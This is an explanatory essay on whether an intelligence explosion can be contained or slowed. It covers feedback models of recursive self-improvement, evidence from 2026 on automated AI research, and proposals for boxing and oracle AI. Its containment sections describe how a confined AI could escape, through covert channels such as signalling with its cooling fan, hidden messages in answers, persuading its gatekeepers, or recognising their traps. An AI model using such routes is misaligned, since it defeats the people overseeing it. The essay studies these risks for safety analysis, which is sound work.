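# Containing or slowing an intelligence explosion: proposals and feasibility

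## What an intelligence explosion is and the two proposed safeguards

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability in which each generation of systems builds a more capable successor. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for decades it interested mainly futurists, science-fiction readers and a few academics. It is now a practical concern because AI companies use their models to help build the next ones.

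People worried about the consequences of an intelligence explosion have proposed two safeguards. One is containment (also called boxing, confinement or leakproofing), which means keeping an AI system from affecting the outside world except through approved channels. The other is slowing development so that people can study each generation of systems before the next one exists.

### Good's argument

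The statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

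Good added a condition that later writers often omit when they quote the passage: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Both safeguards are meant for a machine that is not. But the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and Good thought it more likely than not that someone would do so before the year 2000. Good was wrong about the date but closer on the design, which was expected to involve "vast artificial neural circuitry". Today's leading models are artificial neural networks.

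The mechanism behind the explosion is now called recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes it as a chain in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. He applies the term whether people do nearly all the work or none of it, and whether the gains explode, speed progress up by some multiple, or fizzle out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computers, not only through one program that rewrites its own code. The improvements from each cycle must add to the capacity for making improvements in the next.

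Recursive self-improvement is "full" when no human takes part. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that full recursive self-improvement has not happened yet and could in principle be avoided, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is a property of certain equations. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. A process that levelled off far above every human being would not meet this strict definition, but it would still be the event that Good had in mind, so his looser meaning is the useful one for judging safeguards.

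### How developers make today's models

Good was speculating about a machine nobody had built, but developers now build AI systems in a fairly standard way, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. In pre-training, a developer feeds a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal connections to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding good outputs. Running the finished model also takes chips, especially when it reasons at length before answering.

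Compute is the processing power used to develop and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Capabilities research is work that makes models more able, as opposed to making them safer or serving customers. All three kinds of work use the same chips, so a company that gives more compute to one has less for the others.

### Chalmers's three steps

Good's reasoning packs several assumptions into a few sentences. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took it apart, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which piece fails. ("Singularity" has several meanings, and Chalmers uses it for an intelligence explosion of Good's kind.) The argument runs through three levels of ability:

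- AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The common word for this level is superintelligence: AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task.

Chalmers then argues that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. He keeps the time limits deliberately loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems.

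Chalmers gives two arguments for the step to human-level AI. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and people will probably learn to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it faster. This step needed more defence in 2010 than it does now. At that time, Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

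The step from AI to AI+ depends on whether the method used to create AI can be easily extended. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Brain simulation has the same drawback, because once the simulation is perfect, refining it further adds nothing. With machine learning, however, improving the learning algorithm or training for longer should produce a more able system. Today's frontier models come from machine learning, and for much of the past decade developers improved them largely by making the training runs bigger, which supports Chalmers's view on this point.

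The last step, from AI+ to AI++, is Good's argument. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the gap in intelligence between them. Chalmers claims that if each system is smarter than its maker by at least δ, it can design a successor smarter than itself by at least δ. Then AI₁ can make AI₂, AI₂ can make AI₃, and enough steps of that size will pass any given level of intelligence. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

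The outcome depends heavily on whether the gains in intelligence hold up from one generation to the next. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is over 100 times as intelligent as the original, and Chalmers gives a hundredfold gain as an example of a threshold for superintelligence. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point, however many generations follow.

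Chalmers expects the better case because small differences in ability can make large differences in what gets built. By most measures, Alan Turing was not enormously more intelligent than an average person, yet he helped design the computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but it is one comparison at one point on the scale, and the thesis has to hold over many generations.

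In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his later response to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers regretted that none of them had focused on the proportionality thesis and conceded that the argument may depend largely on it. He also recounts a parody from a teacher in a Berkeley audience, which defines a superteacher as someone trained to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" must follow. Nobody expects this to happen. The parody's argument probably fails because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the brain sets a limit anyway. Defenders of the original argument have to show that designing AI is unlike teaching in these respects. One difference is that a designer can change the machine's capacity, whereas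 a teacher cannot change the pupil's brain. This gives some reason to hope that the proportionality thesis holds, but it falls well short of demonstrating it.

Economists have since put the thesis in measurable terms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines how much a one-unit gain in the capability of today's models adds to the capability of the next generation. If that effect is large enough, progress accelerates on its own. The same analysis finds that the explosion Good said would "unquestionably" follow is not guaranteed if new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, or if one slow part of the process holds back the rest.

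Another objection is that intelligence is not a single thing and that nobody can measure it across minds as different as a person and a program. Chalmers replies that the argument can be made without the concept of intelligence. It needs only an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, where a program that is better at programming can write one that is better still. That ability must also be linked to others that people care about, such as doing science or waging war.

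### What could prevent it

Chalmers allows for several obstacles. Intelligence might have an upper limit close to the human level, though it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had just reached it. Returns might diminish, as in the halving series, which Chalmers considers the most serious obstacle in the nature of intelligence itself. Even then, a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would produce some of the same effects. The self-feeding ability might have little to do with the abilities that matter. Energy, money or other resources might run short, as resources do in most natural feedback loops, or a disaster such as a world war might stop the work.

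Finally, people or the AI systems themselves might decide not to proceed. Chalmers thinks a lack of will, or active prevention, is the most likely thing to stop an explosion, but he doubts that prevention could last indefinitely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent one, for fear that a foreign power would get there first.

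The list is still relevant sixteen years later. Anthropic's essay describes a future in which progress stalls because of diminishing returns to larger training runs and shortages of chips and electricity. Anthropic considers this unlikely because none of the abilities it can measure has levelled off yet. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) surveys critics, including the philosopher David Thorstad, who argue that the case for an intelligence explosion relies on poorly supported assumptions about accelerating growth. AI researchers still disagree about whether an explosion is possible, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

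Safeguards are worth considering before that dispute is settled, because even a fairly small chance of an explosion matters given the effects Ord expects. It would speed up the growth of AI abilities relative to safety research and to society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones. A single AI with bad aims could corrupt every system descended from it. A company or country a few months ahead of its rivals could gain an overwhelming advantage.

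### Internal and external constraints

Chalmers divides the possible precautions into two classes. Internal constraints apply to a system's abilities, values and dispositions. Designers might build an AI that answers questions and has no goals of its own, or one that values human welfare. Chalmers expects that someone will eventually build a less limited system, and warns that good values in one generation may not survive into the next, for example if a crisis requires a powerful successor quickly. Values can also do harm without being hostile, as they would in a system that prized scientific progress but was indifferent to human existence. Training makes values harder to control, because a developer who rewards good behaviour shapes them only indirectly.

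External constraints limit what the system can reach. Chalmers mainly proposes building AI inside a simulated world and observing it before giving it any access to the real one. The ideal version is the "leakproof singularity", an entire intelligence explosion inside a simulation from which nothing gets out. Chalmers judges this unattainable for a superintelligence but worth approximating for weaker systems.

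A footnote boils all this down to seven maxims:

1. "Human-based AI first", if possible. Simulated or enhanced human brains would start out with roughly human values.
2. If that fails, give AI systems human-friendly values.
3. Make the first AI systems averse to creating successors.
4. "Go slow."
5. "Create AI in virtual worlds."
6. "No red pills." In the film *The Matrix* a red pill lets people out of a simulated world; nothing done inside the AI's world should have that effect.
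7. "Minimize input." The less a system knows about people, the less it can do to talk or trick its way out.

Maxims 5 to 7 cover containment, and maxims 3 and 4 cover slower development. Developers have already gone against several of the seven. Machine learning reached the frontier before brain simulation did. Frontier models learn from text gathered across the internet, which is far from minimal input. Anthropic delegates a growing share of AI development to Claude instead of making it averse to creating successors. Maxim 2 is still the aim of a field of research, and both safeguards would give that research more time.

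Chalmers wanted to build a reluctance to go fast into the machine itself, whereas most current proposals ask companies or governments to slow or pause development. A pause is a temporary stop to improving frontier models, while pacing means deliberately limiting how fast they improve, without necessarily stopping. Scientific American reported that in June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt work on frontier models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has proposed conditional pacing, in which policy would push money, chips and staff out of risky work and into safety research or wider use of existing AI if automated AI research crossed a set danger threshold.

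People who rely on these safeguards, or judge someone else's plan for them, need to know whether either can work. Their decisions come in a rough order. They first need to estimate how fast the explosion would be, because one that takes ten years leaves time for remedies that one lasting a few months does not. Then they need to decide how to build the enclosure and what to let out of it, and check the design against computability theory and the record of AI systems that have already left their test environments. If containment leaves too much risk, the next decision is whether and how to slow development. A slowdown requires a way to check that it is happening, an answer to rival countries that keep going, and somebody with the authority to impose it.

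## Estimating how fast AI could improve itself

Both safeguards depend on people having time to test a new model, debate the results and act on them before its successor arrives. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic finished training two new models in roughly the same months, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An eleven-week inspection is reasonable if each generation of models lasts three years, but if a generation lasts one month, the inspectors will always be reporting on an outdated model.

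### A simple feedback model

The usual model describes a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do all of the AI research, the stock of chips stays fixed, and every gain comes from better software. Software ability doubles when the same chips can do twice as much, for example by running twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. The parameter r is the number of times software ability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which is all the effort that has gone into the field so far.

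Because of diminishing returns, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the researchers are software too, so there are now twice as many of them. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives the length of each doubling relative to the last:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each doubling takes less time than the last, and slows if r is below 1, even though no human is delaying it.

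Suppose the first doubling takes three months. At r = 1.2, the second needs 1.78 times as much research from twice the workforce, so it takes 0.89 times as long, or about 2.7 months. At r = 0.7 it needs 2.69 times as much research and takes about four months. That is a small difference at first, but it compounds:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
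| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 2,900 years | 4,500 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 3.6 years | 13 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1 month | 19 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 1 day | 8 months |

Ten doublings are a 1,024-fold improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that better algorithms brought a gain of about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, measured by the time it takes to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. So the table shows roughly how long it would take to repeat the last seven years of software progress and go slightly further. At r = 1.2, the third doubling would take less time than METR's eleven-week study.

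The result also depends on the three-month starting point. A 700-fold gain in seven years is one doubling every nine months, so the example assumes that full automation immediately triples the pace. Without that initial jump, ten doublings at r = 1.2 would take nearly five years instead of 19 months.

r also cannot stay constant. If it stayed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 27.5 months, which is the "infinity in finite time" of the economists' strict definition. Real software would reach some limit first, and r would fall as it approached that limit, so the model is more useful for the first several doublings than for the end of the process.

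### Published estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a field's research effort and software efficiency have grown. If cumulative effort doubled every twelve months and efficiency doubled every ten, r would be 1.2.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated r for AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research nonprofit. They concluded that r could well be above 1, in which case the feedback would overcome diminishing returns. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, then at the research group Epoch AI, compared several kinds of software and got estimates both above and below 1. Their estimate for Stockfish, a chess program whose developers keep detailed records of their tests, was about 0.8.

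Davidson and Tom Houlden put these uncertainties into a simulation in a companion paper for Forethought, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They let r start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and also varied the initial jump in speed and the distance to the limits of software. They gave about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

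The table gives eight months at one end of the range from 0.4 to 3.6 and 4,500 years at the other. The probabilities therefore depend heavily on how Davidson and Houlden weighted values that cannot be distinguished using the data. Research effort is also hard to measure, and AI is not much like chess software.

Estimates of r could also be too high, because AI algorithms improved while computing power was growing rapidly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that algorithmic progress has historically depended on that growth. If bigger computers produced some of the gains attributed to researchers, r would be lower once computing power stops growing.

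### Whether scarce compute would hold back experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas by training models, so a million more researchers might be of little use if they all had to share the same chips. Economists describe this constraint using the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and compute. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a fixed supply of compute. If σ is below 1, that supply caps the pace of research, however many researchers there are.

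The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. In the standard formula, with equal weight on labour and compute, unlimited labour can speed research up by at most a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 4 when σ is two-thirds and 512 when σ is 0.9. Both cases count as "bottlenecked by compute", but an explosion that stops at 4 times the starting pace is a different problem from one that stops at 512 times.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Using total research compute, they got a σ of 2.58, which means that labour easily replaces compute. σ fell to about zero when they accounted for the growing size of frontier models, which means that extra labour without extra compute would add almost nothing. They made this adjustment because a company with ten times the compute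 can run no more full-scale experiments than before if its models are also ten times as large. The data are patchy and partly guesswork, but the bigger difficulty is that the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to be full-scale.

Davidson, writing for Forethought, disputed the objection that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back AI progress. He argued that better researchers can test ideas on small models, choose experiments more carefully and stop failing ones early, and that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. He also noted that companies kept finding better algorithms over the past decade even though their models grew about as fast as their compute, so the number of full-scale experiments they could run grew little. That would be odd if the number of such experiments were the constraint. Ho and Whitfill replied in an article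 for Epoch AI that historical data could not settle the question and called for experiments. An AI company could run one by giving comparable research teams different amounts of compute.

OpenAI's November 2026 report *Research acceleration* describes a survey that asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their AI agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. This suggests that better assistance can replace some compute at today's levels, but it is weak evidence about a company with thousands of times more AI labour and the same chips.

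Research may have bottlenecks other than compute. A July 2026 report by Phil Trammell for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), argues that limits on doing research in parallel could delay an explosion even after full automation. Some experiments cannot begin until others have finished, so a thousand researchers do not work a thousand times as fast as one. Tasks that AI cannot do would also limit the pace of research more as AI sped up the rest. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their present speed, research could never go more than ten times as fast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI sees both hard-to-automate tasks and compute as possible constraints.

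### How much AI research is already automatic

Current measurements show how close the world is to the model's starting point, but none of them estimates r, because people still do part of the research and companies keep adding chips.

OpenAI estimates how often its agents finish research tasks unaided, grouped by how long the task would take a person. The success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It also varies by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

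Researchers chose to hand over these tasks, and their choices may have changed as the agents improved. The figures also leave out most of the thinking about what to try. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same data, OpenAI's staff still credited people with most of the key ideas behind its newest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. In pre-training, though, one researcher said that an agent had suggested important ideas.

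In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses the company data to argue that popular forecasts are far too aggressive. He calculates that agents' success rate drops below 80% once tasks are longer than about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks put those limits 33 and 41 times higher. Some gap was predictable, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, but Naam finds that it is widening. The gap is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on benchmarks alone. It is weaker evidence about how much agents speed up research, since an agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher many hours if its failures are easy to spot.

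Anthropic grades its research by how much of the work AI does. By August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person oversees it. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area. Anthropic and OpenAI have no common method for grading this, so Anthropic's 26% is not comparable to OpenAI's 46%.

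AI models look less capable of speeding up AI research when their cost is compared with that of people. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that people needed about $2,500 for each 1% gain. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved gains of 1% and 1.5%, and no model was better value than people on budgets above $3,300. But the task had few easy gains left after volunteers had competed on it for nearly two years, and both models are now a generation or more old.

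Fist, Khan and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence for IFP in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026). In one open-ended safety project lasting five to seven days, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers. The review also cites a simple METR forecast that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Company leaders expect this sooner, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has set a target of March 2028 for a true automated researcher. Fist and colleagues conclude that empirical evidence supports rapid progress towards full automation, but that the effect of automation on the pace of AI is much less clear.

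### Whether progress has sped up

The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI progress comes from METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

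METR also gave reasons for caution, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real gain. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. To allow for such problems, METR widened its range to between 1.3 and 3 times. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative.

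Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. That does not quite contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute as an explanation, because a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff.

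Industry-wide data show less of a speed-up. Fist and colleagues found no recent acceleration in Epoch AI's independent index as of August 2026. On OpenAI's internal version of that index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI reports since late 2024, but the two figures cover different periods. Epoch AI did find an earlier acceleration, around the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering. It appeared on three of four measures, the exception being a set of unusual programming problems with few attempts allowed. So a new training method can speed up progress without any feedback from automated research, and it may do so only on the kinds of task that companies train for.

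In November 2026, a far larger acceleration appeared in a different measure, pre-training loss. This is a score for how badly a model predicts text before later refinement, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the loss of the company's models had fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training data, would have suggested a slowdown.

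Seven times faster loss reduction does not mean that AI is improving seven times faster, because the measure leaves out post-training. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later and was far more able. OpenAI was therefore making its gains elsewhere during the comparison period, so almost any renewed progress in pre-training would look dramatic beside it. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that its test data are limited.

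OpenAI attributes the faster fall in loss mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. The loss data are therefore weak evidence for a feedback loop so far. Pachocki still thinks AI could bring a rush of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, as it already has in mathematics.

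*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines whether today's feedback is strong enough to sustain an acceleration without growth in human labour or compute. This requires a 1% improvement in algorithms to raise the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, the same threshold as r = 1 in the simple model. On the Epoch index, each extra point of capability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the actual figure has been about 9% and rising.

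The 9% may be too high, because it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity. METR treated similar reports at Anthropic, where staff said the newest model made them 12 times as productive, as very weak evidence. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as a loose first draft and say the link from better models to faster algorithmic progress is the most uncertain. They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

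On this evidence, progress at one leading company has probably accelerated by a factor of about two, and a self-sustaining explosion has probably not begun. The outcome after full automation is much less certain, because the plausible values of r lie on both sides of 1. Designers of safeguards cannot count on having a year to study each generation, because a safeguard that needs that long would be adequate for most of the process at r = 0.7 but useless from the start at r = 1.2.

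## Designing an enclosure for an AI system

People who enclose an AI system want to keep it from affecting the world, but this conflicts with their need to learn enough about it to decide whether to use it, release it or shut it down.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the ways of controlling a superintelligence into capability control and motivation selection. Capability control limits what a system can do, and includes boxing, deliberately poor hardware or data, and tripwires that shut the system down if it becomes too dangerous. Motivation selection tries to give the system safe aims. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) summarises this scheme, then argues that containment cannot be guaranteed even in theory. An enclosure is a form of capability control, but some designers also try to shape the system's aims because they do not trust confinement alone.

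### Growing AI in a simulated world

Chalmers begins by warning that an AI with a body might compete with people for space and energy, and could physically hurt them. An AI in a simulated world could act freely there without directly affecting the real world.

He concedes that a perfectly leakproof world is "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI is useless to people unless it has some effect on them, and even watching it lets information out. The builders will presumably also keep some way of connecting the system to the internet or to machines, and a system that understood people well enough could influence their decision to use that connection.

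Chalmers wants to restrict the information that enters the simulated world as well as what leaves it. Banning conversation would not be enough, because a superintelligence that had read human texts could model human psychology and behave in whatever way would lead its observers to release it. The builders must therefore keep information about people out of the simulated world. Some will get in anyway, because people designed that world, and its inhabitants could look for traces of the designers. Chalmers imagines an "unintelligent design" movement among the inhabitants that searches for evidence of their creators' weaknesses.

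Frontier models learn from human text, so developers would have to give up the method that produced these models' abilities and start again with a system trained only on simulated experience.

Simulating an entire physical world would also take enormous processing power, and simulating brains in microscopic detail would take even more. Chalmers suggests a less demanding version with simple physics, in which one process runs the world and another runs the inhabitants' minds. Inhabitants who examined their own bodies would find no brain, and would probably conclude, like Descartes, that mind and body are separate. They would also find it harder to inspect or improve their own minds, unless the operators gave them special access. They could build computers inside their world and develop AI on those, but simulating those computers would again take a lot of processing power.

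In either version, the host computer limits growth inside the simulation. An explosion there would run on a fixed stock of chips, as in the case that the parameter r describes, except that the operators could also take chips away. Chalmers thinks this limit may be good because people could study early systems without worrying about an explosion.

The design also makes the system less useful, since a system with no information about the human body cannot design a medicine for it. If a system seemed benign, Chalmers would lower the barriers gradually, first allowing limited communication and later giving it physical devices and access to its own code. Each step would remove some of the protection that came from the system's lack of information.

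### The moral objection to confinement

Observers who decide that the inhabitants of a simulation are dangerous could switch the simulation off, but Chalmers objects that this "would be a form of genocide" if the inhabitants are conscious. He would instead leave them in isolation and slow down the simulation's clock while people worked on other systems in other virtual worlds.

The objection depends on whether an AI can be conscious. Chalmers thinks that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, so a computer with the right organisation would have it. Other philosophers, including Ned Block and John Searle, lean towards the view that only biological systems can be conscious, in which case the objection would not apply. No instrument can detect consciousness, so the operators would have to choose without knowing. The choice would matter more after an intelligence explosion, because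 a simulation that had run for many generations might contain a large population.

Slowing the clock should not hurt the inhabitants, because their thoughts would slow down along with their surroundings. But it only postpones the decision. At a thousandth of normal speed, a century would feel to them like about five weeks, and somebody would have to keep the computer running the whole century.

### The confinement problem and covert channels

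In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) treated Chalmers's ideal as a computer security problem. He defined the AI confinement problem as keeping an AI system in an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside without authorisation, whether through legitimate or covert channels.

The terms come from Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, who was writing about ordinary software. Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, asked how customers could run somebody else's program on their confidential data and be sure that it would not pass the data to its owner. A program that gives wrong answers at least leaves evidence for a complaint, whereas a program that leaks usually leaves none. Lampson identified three types of channel:

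- Storage channels are places where the program can write something that an outsider can later read, such as a file.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for using the program, which could encode a message because the owner receives a copy.
- Covert channels are effects that nobody intended as a means of communication, such as the load that the program puts on the computer, which other programs can detect.

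Security researchers now generally count storage channels as covert channels too. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that signals in Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan.

A program that calls no other program cannot leak information, but Lampson considered such "total isolation" impractical, because even routine operations involve the operating system. He therefore let a confined program call others if they were also confined or if the customer trusted them. The operating system has to be trusted, and it must block every channel through which information could leak. Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to find all these channels, even in a moderately complex system.

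His remedy for legitimate and covert channels is "masking", in which the customer determines what the program puts into them. The operating system enforces this, for instance by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk activity. Because enforcement can be inefficient, a customer who will accept some leakage can limit the capacity of the covert channels instead. How much leakage is acceptable depends on how long the program runs. At one bit per second, a program leaks about 11 kilobytes a day, or several pages of text, and the equivalent of a short book in a month.

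These rules fit AI badly. Masking works for a bill because the customer can calculate what the bill should be, but people would ask a more intelligent system for answers they can't calculate themselves. Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory between uses. That was easy to arrange for most programs in 1973, but it would stop an AI from learning from experience.

A useful enclosure needs at least one open channel, and Yampolskiy proposes restricting what passes through it. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) describes his scheme, which grades communication by how much information the system and its operators share. The scheme also includes a category of safe questions and a protocol to keep hidden messages out of the answers. The grades let operators choose how much usefulness to give up, so they are not limited to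 either no communication or unrestricted communication. Yampolskiy claims only that his protocol might delay harm from a superintelligence while people benefit from it. He thinks secure long-term confinement is unlikely and hopes to give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

### An oracle that only answers questions

An oracle is a contained AI system that may only answer questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed ways to control one. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives a shorter account and contrasts oracles with "genies", which carry out their owners' wishes, and with "sovereign" AI, which pursues its own goals.

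The companion paper argues for confining a superintelligent oracle even though it might persuade people to release it. A good physical enclosure would leave persuasion as the only way out and would keep the system away from factories and tools. A safe oracle is also much easier to define than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to have different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. However, its owners could still misuse those answers.

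The box might be a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, buried in a concrete bunker and surrounded by explosives that a gatekeeper could set off. The oracle would have no mechanical arms and little or no control over moving parts. These physical precautions are deliberately crude because simple barriers are more reliable than sophisticated ones. An AI might hack an advanced electronic lock, but it cannot break down a wall without limbs. The difficulty today is that the chips that train a frontier model would need a very large bunker.

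Informational precautions include restricting the form of the answers, resetting the oracle after each run, and running it on nested virtual machines (simulated computers inside one another). Resetting prevents some long-term plans from developing, much as Lampson's ban on memory prevents a program from collecting data. If the oracle is conscious, resetting it also raises Chalmers's moral objection again. The companion paper compares boxing to putting a person in solitary confinement.

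*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* ranks restricting input below these other measures, whereas Chalmers considers it essential. An oracle's users have to ask it questions, and every question reveals something about them. They cannot calculate how much a superintelligence would infer. Chalmers can avoid this problem by asking the AI no questions.

The value of restricting input also depends on how much a very intelligent system can learn from a little data, which nobody knows. Babcock and colleagues cite two opposing views. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has speculated that such a system would learn much of how the world works from very little data. Dileep George, who co-founded the AI company Vicarious, argued that acquiring knowledge takes a lot of gradual observation. If George is right, hiding information could give substantial protection, at least for a while.

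According to the companion paper, there is more room to improve the oracle's motives than its containment. Designers broadly want the oracle to stay in the box, answer truthfully and not plot against them. They could write these aims as rules, but even "stay in the box" requires a definition of the oracle. The definition would have to cover exact copies, slightly altered copies, other programs that behave the same way and groups of programs that together do the same job.

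Rewarding good behaviour avoids the need for exact definitions, but finding out what a system has learned from rewards is harder than confirming that it follows a mathematical statement of its goals. Developers of frontier models face this harder problem because they train the models partly with rewards.

Designers could also set a trap by leaving something valuable where the oracle is forbidden to go. According to the companion paper, such traps are important during early development but almost useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise them.

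### Engineering a container for tests

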